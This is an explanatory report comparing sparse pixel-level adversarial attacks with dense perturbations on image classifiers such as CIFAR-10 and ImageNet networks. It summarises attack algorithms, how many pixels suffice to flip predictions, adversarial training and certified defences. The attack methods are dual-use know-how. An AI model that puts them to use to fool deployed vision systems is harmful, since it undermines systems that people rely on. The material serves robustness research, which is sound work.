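# What sparse adversarial attacks reveal about the brittleness of classifiers, compared with dense perturbations

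## What is a sparse perturbation, and how does it differ from a dense one?

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input of a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, although the content of the input stays the same. Most of the research concerns photographs. A dense attack shifts nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice, while a sparse attack changes only a few pixels but can turn them any colour. Networks that are highly accurate on ordinary photographs fail under both, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Dense attacks test how much damage faint changes do when they add up across an image, and sparse attacks test how easily a few pixels can change the classifier's answer while thousands of others stay fixed.

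*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a classifier as a function that takes n numbers and returns m scores, one for each class. For a colour image, the n numbers, or features, are the red, green and blue values of every pixel, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score.

An attacker tries to reduce the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier scores a photograph of a cat 4.1 for "cat" and 2.9 for "dog", with every other class lower, the margin is 1.2. Once the margin falls below zero, the classifier gets the image wrong, and the altered image is an adversarial example. This is enough for an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong class. A targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "truck", so it needs a change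 at least as large as the smallest successful untargeted change to the same image.

An adversarial attack means little unless the attacker's changes are limited, since an unrestricted attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. The threat model defines which changes the attacker may make, and researchers usually choose them so that none should alter the true label. Researchers also state what the attacker knows. A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, which indicate how each score responds to a slight change in each input, while a black-box attack can use only the model's outputs.

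### Measuring a change

Changing an input of four features from (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is a perturbation of (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8). There are four common ways to measure its size.

- L0 distance counts the features that differ: 2.
- L1 distance adds up the absolute changes: 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.
- L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.
- L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 0.8.

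A sparse perturbation can change at most k inputs, which is a limit on L0 distance, but each changed input may take any allowed value. A dense perturbation may change every input, within a limit on L-infinity or L2 distance.

L0 is not a norm, although papers routinely call it one, because a norm has to scale with the vector. Halving the change above to (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) halves the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances, but the L0 distance is still 2. L0 is still a valid distance, which computer scientists call Hamming distance.

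The limits also define sets with very different shapes. All the images within L-infinity distance ε of a photograph form a box around it. The box is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The L0 set is not convex. An attacker limited to one feature can make the change (1, 0) or (0, 1), but not the halfway change (0.5, 0.5), which alters two features. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) illustrates this with an image of three grey pixels. The one-pixel attacker can move along three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image, and the two-pixel attacker can move on three planes. In general, the set is a union of flat k-dimensional slices, one for each choice of k inputs. For 20 pixels out of 1,024, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ such choices.

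*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) notes that these slices are also unbounded, so only the valid range of pixel values limits them. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested a simple sparse attack that ignored this range. The attack fooled an ImageNet network almost every time by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but its success rate dropped to 13% once the altered pixels were clipped to the valid range. Clipping hardly affects dense attacks, because few of their small changes push pixels outside the range.

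The shape of the set determines which search methods work. The standard dense attack, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the direction given by the gradient, returns to the nearest point of the box, and repeats. The sparse version returns to the nearest point of the L0 set instead. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, find that point by clipping every pixel to its legal range, then keeping the k changes that bring the result closest to the point the step reached and undoing the rest. Although this projection can be computed, Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, report that the resulting attack tends to get stuck at a poor choice of pixels.

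The gradient is also less useful for sparse attacks, because it predicts the effect of small changes and these attacks change each pixel by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the gradient's prediction with the actual change in margin when an attack adds one more pixel. Partway through a search, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist dense attacks, and about zero or negative on ImageNet models. This partly explains why L0 attacks are, according to *σ-zero* (2024), the least studied of the common types.

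A popular workaround is to limit L1 distance instead, which gives a convex set and often yields sparse changes, but does not guarantee them. A common L1 limit for small colour images is 12, which allows an attacker to turn four pixels from black to white or to change all 3,072 features by just under one brightness level each.

### Two budgets on one image

The image in that example comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features. Research in this field also often uses MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST holds handwritten digits as 28×28 greyscale images, each with 784 pixels and 784 features. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually resize to 224×224, giving 50,176 pixels and 150,528 features.

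*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that uses an L-infinity limit of 8/255 for dense attacks on CIFAR-10, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. For sparse attacks, Zhong and Liu use a limit of 20 pixels.

| Largest change allowed | Pixels changed | Largest change to one feature | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
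| Dense, L-infinity 8/255 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 96 | 1.7 |
| Sparse, 20 pixels | 20 | 1 | 60 | 7.7 |
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.7 |

By total change the dense budget is the larger of the two. By Euclidean length the sparse budget is more than four times as large, because squaring rewards concentration. The last row is the striking one: a single pixel that goes from black to white moves the image about as far, in Euclidean terms, as the entire dense budget. It also overshoots the leaderboard's separate L2 limit of 0.5 more than three times over. (The sparse figures are ceilings. A feature that starts at 0.5 can move by only 0.5, so on a uniformly mid-grey image 20 pixels permit an L1 change of 30 and an L2 change of 3.9.)

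Neither set of perturbations contains the other. A small change to every pixel breaks the 20-pixel limit, and a large change to one pixel breaks the 8/255 limit. The sets share only small changes to at most 20 pixels, with a total L1 size below 2. A guarantee for one set therefore doesn't cover most of the perturbations the other allows. There is also no way to convert 8/255 into an equivalent number of pixels, so it makes little sense to judge which kind of attack is stronger by comparing success rates under the two limits.

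Counts of changed inputs also need a unit. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, distinguish a coordinate, which is one colour channel at one location, from a pixel, which is all the channels there. Most image work counts pixels, and a pixel counts once whether one of its channels changes or all three. Changing 20 pixels can therefore mean changing 60 coordinates. A limit of 20 coordinates is much tighter, since it allows all three channels to change in only six pixels. Percentages are also hard to compare across image sizes, since 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.04% of an ImageNet one.

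Some sparse attacks have further restrictions, such as requiring the changed pixels to form one contiguous patch. In this report, "sparse" means that the changed pixels can be anywhere in the image, unless noted otherwise.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Researchers report a classifier's robustness in two ways. One is to search for the minimal perturbation of each image, meaning the smallest change that flips the prediction, and give the average or median size. The other is to fix a budget for the change and give the robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within that budget. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and attacks within the budget flip 30 of those predictions, its robust accuracy is 60%.

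Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. As Croce and colleagues explain, this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the figure. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a large drop for a CIFAR-10 network that Zhong and Liu had trained against sparse attacks. At 20 pixels, its robust accuracy appeared to be 75% under their gradient attack alone. A random search that used no gradients lowered the figure to 35%, and combining all the attacks lowered it to 32%.

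For this reason, researchers usually measure L0 robustness with an ensemble of attacks. Zhong and Liu's Sparse-AutoAttack runs two versions of their gradient attack and one random search, each for up to 10,000 steps, and counts an image as broken if any of the three fools the classifier. Most older sparse results rest on a single attack, so they may overstate a model's robustness.

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form:

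minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training image with label y, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is), and S for the set of allowed changes. In each training step, an attack first finds the change in S that increases the loss most (the inner maximum). Ordinary training on the attacked images then adjusts the model to withstand such changes (the outer minimum). The formula gives no guarantee against changes outside S.

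### Why nobody knows the exact minimum

If an attack flips a prediction by changing nine pixels, nine are enough for that image, but fewer might also work, because the attack may have missed a better combination. When the number of pixels is very small, brute force can nearly settle the question. Croce and Hein begin their search by trying every pixel in each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 trials for a CIFAR-10 image. Trying every pair of pixels in the same way would take about 34 million trials, and trying every set of 20 is infeasible.

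There is probably no shortcut that works in general. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k values in a given input, each 0 or 1, can change a model's answer. This is easy for a linear classifier. Each value adds a known amount to the score, so one can rank the values by how far flipping each would push the score toward the other answer, flip the top k and check the result.

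For neural networks with hidden layers, the same question is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which decades of research have found none. The proof uses one of those problems, vertex cover, which is to find the smallest set of nodes in a graph that touches every edge. It builds a network with one input for each node, whose answer changes exactly when the switched-on nodes touch every edge. If all inputs start at zero, the smallest set of flips that changes the answer corresponds to the smallest cover.

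This worst-case result means that some networks are hard to analyse, but a particular trained network might be easier. Computing exact robust accuracy under the dense limits is also NP-hard, even for very shallow networks, as Croce and colleagues note. NP-hardness therefore does not distinguish sparse attacks from dense ones, although papers on sparse attacks often cite it as a difficulty specific to them.

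Imperfect searches work better for dense perturbations than for sparse ones. Mądry and colleagues restarted their dense attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the attack had come close to the highest loss possible. Sparse searches don't agree this closely, as the drop from 75% to 35% shows. Published pixel counts are therefore upper bounds on the number of changes needed, and are probably looser than the bounds for dense perturbations.

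### The first sparse attacks

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) used gradients to build a saliency map, which ranks inputs by their influence on a chosen class, and altered the top-ranked ones. The attack reached 97% targeted success on MNIST while changing about 4% of the features. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner published the first L0 attack to achieve targeted errors on ImageNet. The same year, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan showed that an attacker did not need gradients; their first method changed the colour of randomly chosen pixels. In 2017 Su and colleagues changed only one pixel per image, which they found by evolving a population of 400 candidates, each a pixel position and a colour. This fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 23% to 35% of images.

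## How many pixels must change to flip an image classifier?

For normally trained image classifiers with no preparation for attacks, changing three pixels is enough to flip the classification of most CIFAR-10 images they get right, and changing 20 is enough for most ImageNet photographs.

The most recent counts come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which introduced an attack called gradient-guided random search (GRS) and ran it for 10,000 steps per image. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels each, a standard ResNet-18 convolutional network still classified 6.0% correctly when the attack could change 5 pixels per image, and 0.1% when it could change 10. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 50,176 pixels each, a standard ResNet-50, a deeper network of the same family, still classified 17.2% correctly when the attack could change 20 pixels, 3.3% at 50 and 0.9% at 100.

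The table adds two smaller tests from the same paper and results from Zhong and Liu on three more datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of images the same size as those in CIFAR-10, ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, which Zhong and Liu resized to 224×224. All counts are in pixels.

| Dataset | Network | Pixels changed | Share of image | Robust accuracy | Attack |
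|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 3 | 0.3% | 20.6% | sAA |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5 | 0.5% | 6.0% | GRS |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.6% | sAA |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | GRS |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | sAA |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 20 | 0.04% | 17.2% | GRS |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50 | 0.1% | 3.3% | GRS |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.2% | 0.9% | GRS |
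| ImageNet-100 | ResNet-34 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.0% | sAA |
| GTSRB | ResNet-34 | 600 | 1.2% | 0.3% | sAA |

Some of the errors would occur without an attack, since standard networks classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only about three quarters of ImageNet photographs. Changing three pixels on CIFAR-10 or 20 pixels on ImageNet flips a little over three quarters of the images that the network had classified correctly. High accuracy does not protect a network from these attacks either, as the traffic-sign network was vulnerable even though it classified 99.9% of unaltered signs correctly.

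### Typical images and stubborn ones

Some researchers report the median number of changes instead. *σ-zero* introduces an attack of the same name, which changes a median of 5 features for both a standard network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The attack can change each colour channel of a pixel separately, so five features occupy between two and five pixels.

In those medians, images that the network already misclassifies count as needing zero changes, according to a footnote in the paper. The results support this. One weak attack, stopped after 100 steps, had a success rate of 5.23% on the standard CIFAR-10 network, whether the limit was 24 changed features or 50. The network misclassifies 5.22% of unaltered images, so nearly all of the attack's successes were images that the network already got wrong.

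Counting already misclassified images as needing zero changes barely moves the median on CIFAR-10. It matters more on ImageNet, where the paper lists an accuracy of 76.5% for its standard network, so nearly a quarter of the counts are zero. The median for correctly classified images would then fall at about the 62nd percentile of the full list. That median must lie between 5 and 24 features, since σ-zero flipped 82.6% of all images by changing at most 24. For two less accurate ImageNet networks, the published median is 0.

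In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) counted only images that the network had classified correctly. The strongest attack they ran, by Brendel and Bethge, starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original. On CIFAR-10 it had to change a median of 8 features for a ResNet-18 and 6 for VGG-19, an older convolutional design. On ImageNet it had to change 25 features for VGG-16 and 37 for Inception-v3. The paper's captions call these counts pixels, but its text makes clear that they are features, so the number of pixels changed could be as low as a third of each count.

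A median also doesn't show how many changes the hardest images need. On the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Césaire and colleagues found that Sparse-RS, a random-search attack, needed a budget of 10 pixels to flip every correctly classified test image. That is at most 30 features, compared with a median of 8. On ImageNet, the attack needed 70 pixels for VGG-16 and 100 for Inception-v3.

Older attacks gave larger counts for the same networks. Modas and colleagues reported in 2018 that their SparseFool attack changed 2.9 times fewer pixels on MNIST, and 2.4 times fewer on CIFAR-10, than Papernot and colleagues' saliency attack. When Césaire and colleagues ran SparseFool on VGG-16, it needed a median of 164 features, more than six times as many as the Brendel and Bethge attack. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack remains the clearest early demonstration that the minimum can be very small. Its success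 rate is a lower bound on the share of images that one pixel can flip, because its search tried only some of the possible positions and colours.

### Image size

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture. The same damage takes three pixels on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, which is about seven times as many pixels but only about a seventh of the share of the image (0.04% instead of 0.3%), so neither the count nor the share can be applied to a different image size.

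A larger image does not always hold more detail. Enlarging a 32×32 picture to 224×224 turns each original pixel into a block of about 49. An attacker who could change the small picture's classification by altering one pixel might have to alter the whole block in the enlarged version. This complicates the GTSRB result, because the original signs are as small as 15×15. If a sign started at 32×32, 600 pixels of the enlarged version cover the area of only about 12 original pixels. Zhong and Liu also give no figure for a smaller budget on this dataset, so their result does not show that flipping a traffic sign's classification requires 600 pixels.

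Resolution affects how easily an attack finds the right pixels to change, as well as affecting the network itself. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested low-resolution traffic signs with a budget of 12 pixels, using networks trained to resist sparse attacks. Sparse-RS succeeded far more often than in earlier work, which the paper attributes to there being fewer pixels to search. On Zhong and Liu's large signs, Sparse-RS failed to fool the ordinary network on 18.0% of images, while a gradient attack failed on only 0.3%. A weak attack can therefore make a high-resolution classifier seem more robust than it is.

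### Classes and targets

CIFAR-10 also has fewer classes than ImageNet, 10 compared with 1,000. Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 isolates the effect of class count better, since their images are the same size. With 10 pixels changed, sAA fools the classifier on almost every image in both datasets, so the weaker attacks are more informative. Among correctly classified images, SparseFool failed on 43% in CIFAR-10 and 27% in CIFAR-100. Croce and Hein's projection attack, PGD0, failed on 12% and 3%.

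More classes therefore seem to make untargeted attacks easier, probably because there are more wrong answers close to the right one. In several of Zhong and Liu's ImageNet-100 examples, the label changes to a similar class, such as from cock to hen or from loggerhead to leatherback turtle. In others it doesn't, as when a great white shark is labeled a tench. But the CIFAR-100 network is also less accurate, at 74.3% against 93.9%, and a network with low accuracy on a dataset may have thin margins regardless of the number of classes.

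For targeted attacks, having more classes appears to have the opposite effect. Césaire and colleagues gave each image a random target class and again searched for a budget at which Sparse-RS always succeeded. They tried budgets in coarse steps, so most of the budgets they found are slightly too high.

| Dataset | Network | Pixels, any wrong class | Pixels, one random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 7 | 25 |
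| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10 | 30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 70 | 500 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 100 | 1,000 |

Targeted attacks change three or four times as many pixels as untargeted ones on CIFAR-10, and seven to ten times as many on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random target is usually quite unlike the photograph, while an untargeted attack only has to reach the nearest class. Even so, 1,000 pixels are only 1.1% of the 299×299 images that Inception-v3 takes.

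### Architecture

Flipping the two VGG networks in the table took somewhat smaller pixel budgets than flipping the networks beside them, although Inception-v3 also takes larger images than VGG-16. The dataset and the target each had a much larger effect than the choice of network.

Evidence on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, is thin. On ImageNet, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested one whose developers had trained it against dense attacks. It kept 26.4% robust accuracy at 50 pixels, while three convolutional networks trained against the same type of attack kept between 4.0% and 7.7%. The four networks also differ in training recipe, so architecture may explain only part of the gap. None of the studies discussed here measured a normally trained vision transformer or a vision-language model (one that takes both images and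 text), so their pixel counts for normally trained networks apply only to convolutional ones.

### How the attacks search

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* offers a simple way to compare the searches that produced these counts. Each search repeatedly proposes a new set of changed pixels and their colours, then uses a rule to decide whether to accept it.

Sparse-RS uses no gradients. It starts with k random pixels, each with every colour channel set to its minimum or maximum. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels with random extreme colours, and it keeps the swap only if the loss moves closer to misclassification. It swaps more pixels at first and only one or two by the end.

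This crude search can work because it accepts only proposals that improve the attack. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are useful to the attacker, and that a 20-pixel attack succeeds once it includes ten of them. A search that accepted every proposal would succeed about once in 70 million steps. One that accepts only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it builds up the useful pixels one at a time.

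**Sparse-PGD (sPGD)** is Zhong and Liu's gradient attack. It stores a colour change for every pixel and a separate score for whether to use that pixel. The k pixels with the highest scores form the current attack. Each step uses gradients to adjust both the scores and the colours, and the attack accepts the result even if it is no better. Small score changes often leave the top k unchanged, so the search can stall. If the same pixels stay selected for three steps in a row, the attack draws new random scores. The "projected" version adjusts the colours of the selected pixels only, while a second version adjusts the colours of all pixels so that a pixel selected later already has a useful colour.

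These details greatly affect how robust a network appears. In one of Zhong and Liu's tests, which used the same CIFAR-10 network throughout, trained against L1 attacks, plain PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% of images unbroken at 20 pixels. Adding the continuous scores and the separate colours lowered the figure to 33.9%, and random redrawing lowered it to 18.1%.

**σ-zero** has no fixed budget and tries to make the number of changed features as small as possible. A count cannot guide gradient descent, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

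number of changes ≈ sum over features of d² / (d² + σ)

Here d is the change to a feature and σ is a small constant, 0.001 by default. A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, almost a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Gradient descent on this sum tends to leave thousands of tiny changes, so after each step the attack cancels every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it when the classification is correct again. In an experiment on one CIFAR-10 network, removing the threshold increased the median number of changed features from 32 to more than 3,000, nearly the whole image.

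**GRS** combines random search with gradients. Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and keeps only the swaps that improve the attack. It uses the gradient to decide which pixels are more likely to enter or leave the set, and it gives each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours. It also avoids proposing the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. The gradient is often a poor guide to large changes, so the attack depends mostly on rejecting swaps that don't help. Without this rule, robust accuracy on the standard ImageNet network at 50 pixels rose from 3.3% to 27.3%.

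SparseFool, the older method, treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image. It finds a nearby dense adversarial example, estimates the slope of the boundary there, and changes the most influential feature as far as necessary or allowed. If that is not enough, it moves on to the next feature. Since real boundaries curve, it usually has to repeat the procedure from the new point.

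### How far to trust the counts

Testing one network with several attacks gives a sense of how much each attack misses. The figures below are robust accuracies for the two standard networks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 23.5% | 48.2% |
| σ-zero | 26.7% | 5.7% |
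| sPGD, all colours adjusted | 18.6% | 21.9% |
| sPGD, selected colours adjusted | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| GRS | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| sAA (both sPGD versions and Sparse-RS) | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| sAA and GRS together | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Comparing attacks by the number of pixels changed is a little unfair to σ-zero, which minimises the number of features changed and counts each colour channel of a pixel as a separate feature. With a budget of 100 features and at most 1,000 steps, *σ-zero* reports that its attack fooled a standard ImageNet network on 99.7% of images, compared with 95.4% for the better version of sPGD and 89.3% for Sparse-RS. The ranking of attacks depends on whether changes are counted in pixels or features, and on the computing time allowed.

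The strongest attacks now give fairly similar results on ordinary networks, but more searching still finds adversarial versions of a few more images. Running an earlier version of GRS twice, from different random starts, lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 5 pixels from 5.8% to 4.6%. The figures at the smallest budgets have more room to fall than those already near zero, such as 0.1% at 10 pixels. Combining sAA and GRS already lowers the 17.2% on ImageNet at 20 pixels to 15.0%.

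Counts for individual images can be much further from the true minimum. Césaire and colleagues report that their own attack changed 17 features on average for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, but 285 for the hardest image. Sparse-RS flipped every one of those images by changing at most 30 features, so the first attack's count for the hardest image was at least nine times the minimum.

The errors are largest when a network has trained against a weak attack. Zhong and Liu tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD0 examples with TRADES, a loss that rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises predictions that shift under attack. The network classified 90.0% of unaltered images correctly, but with 20 pixels changed, its accuracy fell to 85.1% under SparseFool, 61.1% under PGD0 and 4.5% under sAA.

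SparseFool does not limit the number of pixels it changes, so Zhong and Liu cut its output down to 20 pixels, which weakens the attack. PGD0 did not need this change because it works within a fixed pixel limit, and they gave it 300 steps per run, five restarts and a separate attempt at each wrong class. The same attack leaves an ordinary network with only 0.4% robust accuracy. Most images could still be flipped with 20 pixels on the network trained to withstand PGD0's way of searching. Sparse-RS, which ignores gradients, reduced that network's robust accuracy to 4.9% on its own.

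An ordinary network has never trained against an attack, so it has had no opportunity to learn to resist one. This is a good reason to trust its pixel counts more than those for defended networks, though they are still upper bounds on the number of pixels that must change.

### A floor under the counts

Only a proof can show that changing fewer pixels would not flip an image's classification, and the best-known proof method for sparse changes alters the classifier. Randomized ablation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) runs the classifier on many copies of an image, each with all but a few randomly chosen pixels hidden, and outputs the class predicted most often.

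An attacker who changes k pixels can affect only the views that include at least one of them. If the image has N pixels and each view shows s, the share of views affected is

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)^k

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s pixels from N. At worst, every affected vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which shrinks the winner's lead by 2Δ. If the lead is larger than that, no change to k pixels can alter the answer, whatever attack anyone invents. In practice the classifier samples a limited number of views, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

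The formula also shows why these guarantees are small. Suppose each view shows 75 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. Even if every vote agrees, the method can guarantee robustness to at most nine changed pixels, because changing ten would affect more than half of the views. To guarantee robustness to 20, each view could show no more than 34 pixels, or about 3%, and few images are recognisable from so little. The problem is less severe for larger images because Δ depends mainly on the fraction of pixels shown, and the same fraction of an ImageNet photograph is about 1,700 pixels.

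Such a guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, not to the ordinary networks in the tables above. For those networks, the only general lower bound is the trivial one that flipping a correctly classified image takes at least one changed pixel. Croce and Hein's brute-force check of single pixels does not raise this bound, because it does not rule out colours between the extremes. For a little over three quarters of the images that the standard networks classify correctly, the true minimum therefore lies between one and three pixels on CIFAR-10, and between one and 20 on ImageNet. The upper and lower bounds are equal only for images that a single pixel is known to flip, such as those in Su and colleagues' experiments.

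## Why can a few large changes do as much as many small ones?

A classifier's score combines evidence from thousands of inputs. Whether a dense or a sparse attack lowers the score more depends on how the classifier distributes weight among those inputs, and on whether the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a large one.

### The comparison for a linear score

The standard account of dense attacks comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It starts with a linear score w·x, which multiplies each of the n features by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the best attack lowers each feature with a positive weight by ε and raises each feature with a negative weight by ε. Every feature then contributes ε|w_i| to the drop:

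largest dense shift = ε × (sum of all |w_i|)

If the n weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn. It grows with the number of features even when ε stays the same, so changes too small to notice can add up to a large shift.

A sparse attacker can move k features across their whole range, from 0 to 1 or back, and does best with the k features that have the largest weights:

largest sparse shift = sum of the k largest |w_i|

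Dividing both shifts by the total weight shows that the sparse attack moves the score further than the dense one when the top k weights make up more than a fraction ε of the total.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features. A dense attack with a limit of 8/255 shifts the score by 3.1% of the total weight. A sparse attack limited to 60 features, or 20 pixels, shifts it by the share of the weight that those features hold. If all the weights are equal, that share is 60/3,072, or 2.0%, and the dense attack is about 1.6 times as strong. If 60 features hold half of the weight, the sparse attack shifts the score by 50% of the total and is about 16 times as strong.

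Equal weights are the worst case for the sparse attacker, because the k features with the largest weights always hold at least k/n of the total weight. A sparse attack on εn features can therefore match the dense attack on a linear score, however the classifier spreads its weights. In this example, that means 97 features, or 3.2% of the input.

On a uniformly mid-grey image, where no feature can move by more than 0.5, the threshold doubles to 6.3% of the weight, and the advantage falls from 16-fold to eightfold. A limit of 20 pixels is also tighter than a limit of 60 features unless the heaviest features share pixels.

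### Even and uneven weights

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested how much the spread of weights matters. They trained linear classifiers with different penalties on the weights. Penalising the largest weight pushes the weights towards equal size, while penalising the sum of their absolute values pushes many of them to zero. They attacked a spam filter that used 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files that used 114 keyword counts. In both cases, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. For the spam filter, this is because adding or removing k words can shift the score by at most k times the largest weight.

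On the PDF files, however, one classifier resisted the attack better than a standard one despite having less even weights overall. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, so the only weights that mattered were those it could exploit by adding keywords.

The advice reverses for dense attacks. The shift from an L-infinity attack depends on the total weight, and *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows that two-class linear classifiers resist such attacks better when they put their weight in few features. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) reports that training neural networks against L-infinity attacks likewise favours sparse gradients.

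The criterion compares the two attacks only with each other. Neither flips a prediction unless its shift exceeds the margin, and the margin may also grow as features are added. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, whatever the number of dimensions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not vulnerable. The linear account therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why classifiers have margins small enough for those changes to flip a prediction. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did find that image networks get easier to attack as the number of inputs rises, but they could not tell whether the cause is the geometry of the data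 or the design of the networks.

### Where the gradient stops predicting

For a neural network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the size of a change predicts the effect on the margin, though less reliably for large changes.

A lemma in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* puts a limit on the error. Suppose an attack changes the colour of one more pixel. Let C be the number of colour channels and λ the fastest rate at which the gradient at that pixel can change as its colour changes. Then

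|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2

The proof tracks the gradient as the pixel's colour moves in a straight line from its old value to its new one. The further the colour moves, the more the gradient can differ from its starting value. Adding up these differences along the line shows that the error in the predicted change in the margin is at most λ/2 times the squared length of the move. Each of the C channels can change by at most 1, so the squared length is at most C. The change is therefore certain to lower the margin if the predicted drop is larger than λC/2, but may raise it if the predicted drop is smaller.

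Dense attacks suffer less from this problem because the possible error grows with the squared length of the change. Moving a pixel by 8/255 in each channel, instead of across the full range, divides the predicted effect by about 32 but the possible error by about 1,000. If a dense attack does this to all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and the pixels are equally influential and do not interact, the predicted effect equals that of 32 full pixel changes, while the possible error is about that of one. Dense attacks can also recompute the gradient after each small step, whereas a sparse attack must choose pixels before measuring their full effect.

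Nobody has estimated λ for these networks, and the gradients of common networks jump at some points, so the lemma is more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting its size. The same paper therefore measured the errors directly. It paused a sparse search before its 1,000th step, on images whose classification the attack had not yet changed. It then tried every possible single-pixel addition, in the colour indicated by the gradient, and every possible removal. It compared the true effects with the predictions using correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

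| Networks | Predicted and true effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Recommended colour is the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained against dense attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26% to 36% |
| CIFAR-10, two trained against sparse attacks | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 | 13% and 11% |
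| ImageNet, ordinary | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |
| ImageNet, four trained against dense attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15% to 23% |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. The eight candidates in the last column are the colours with every channel at its minimum or maximum, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

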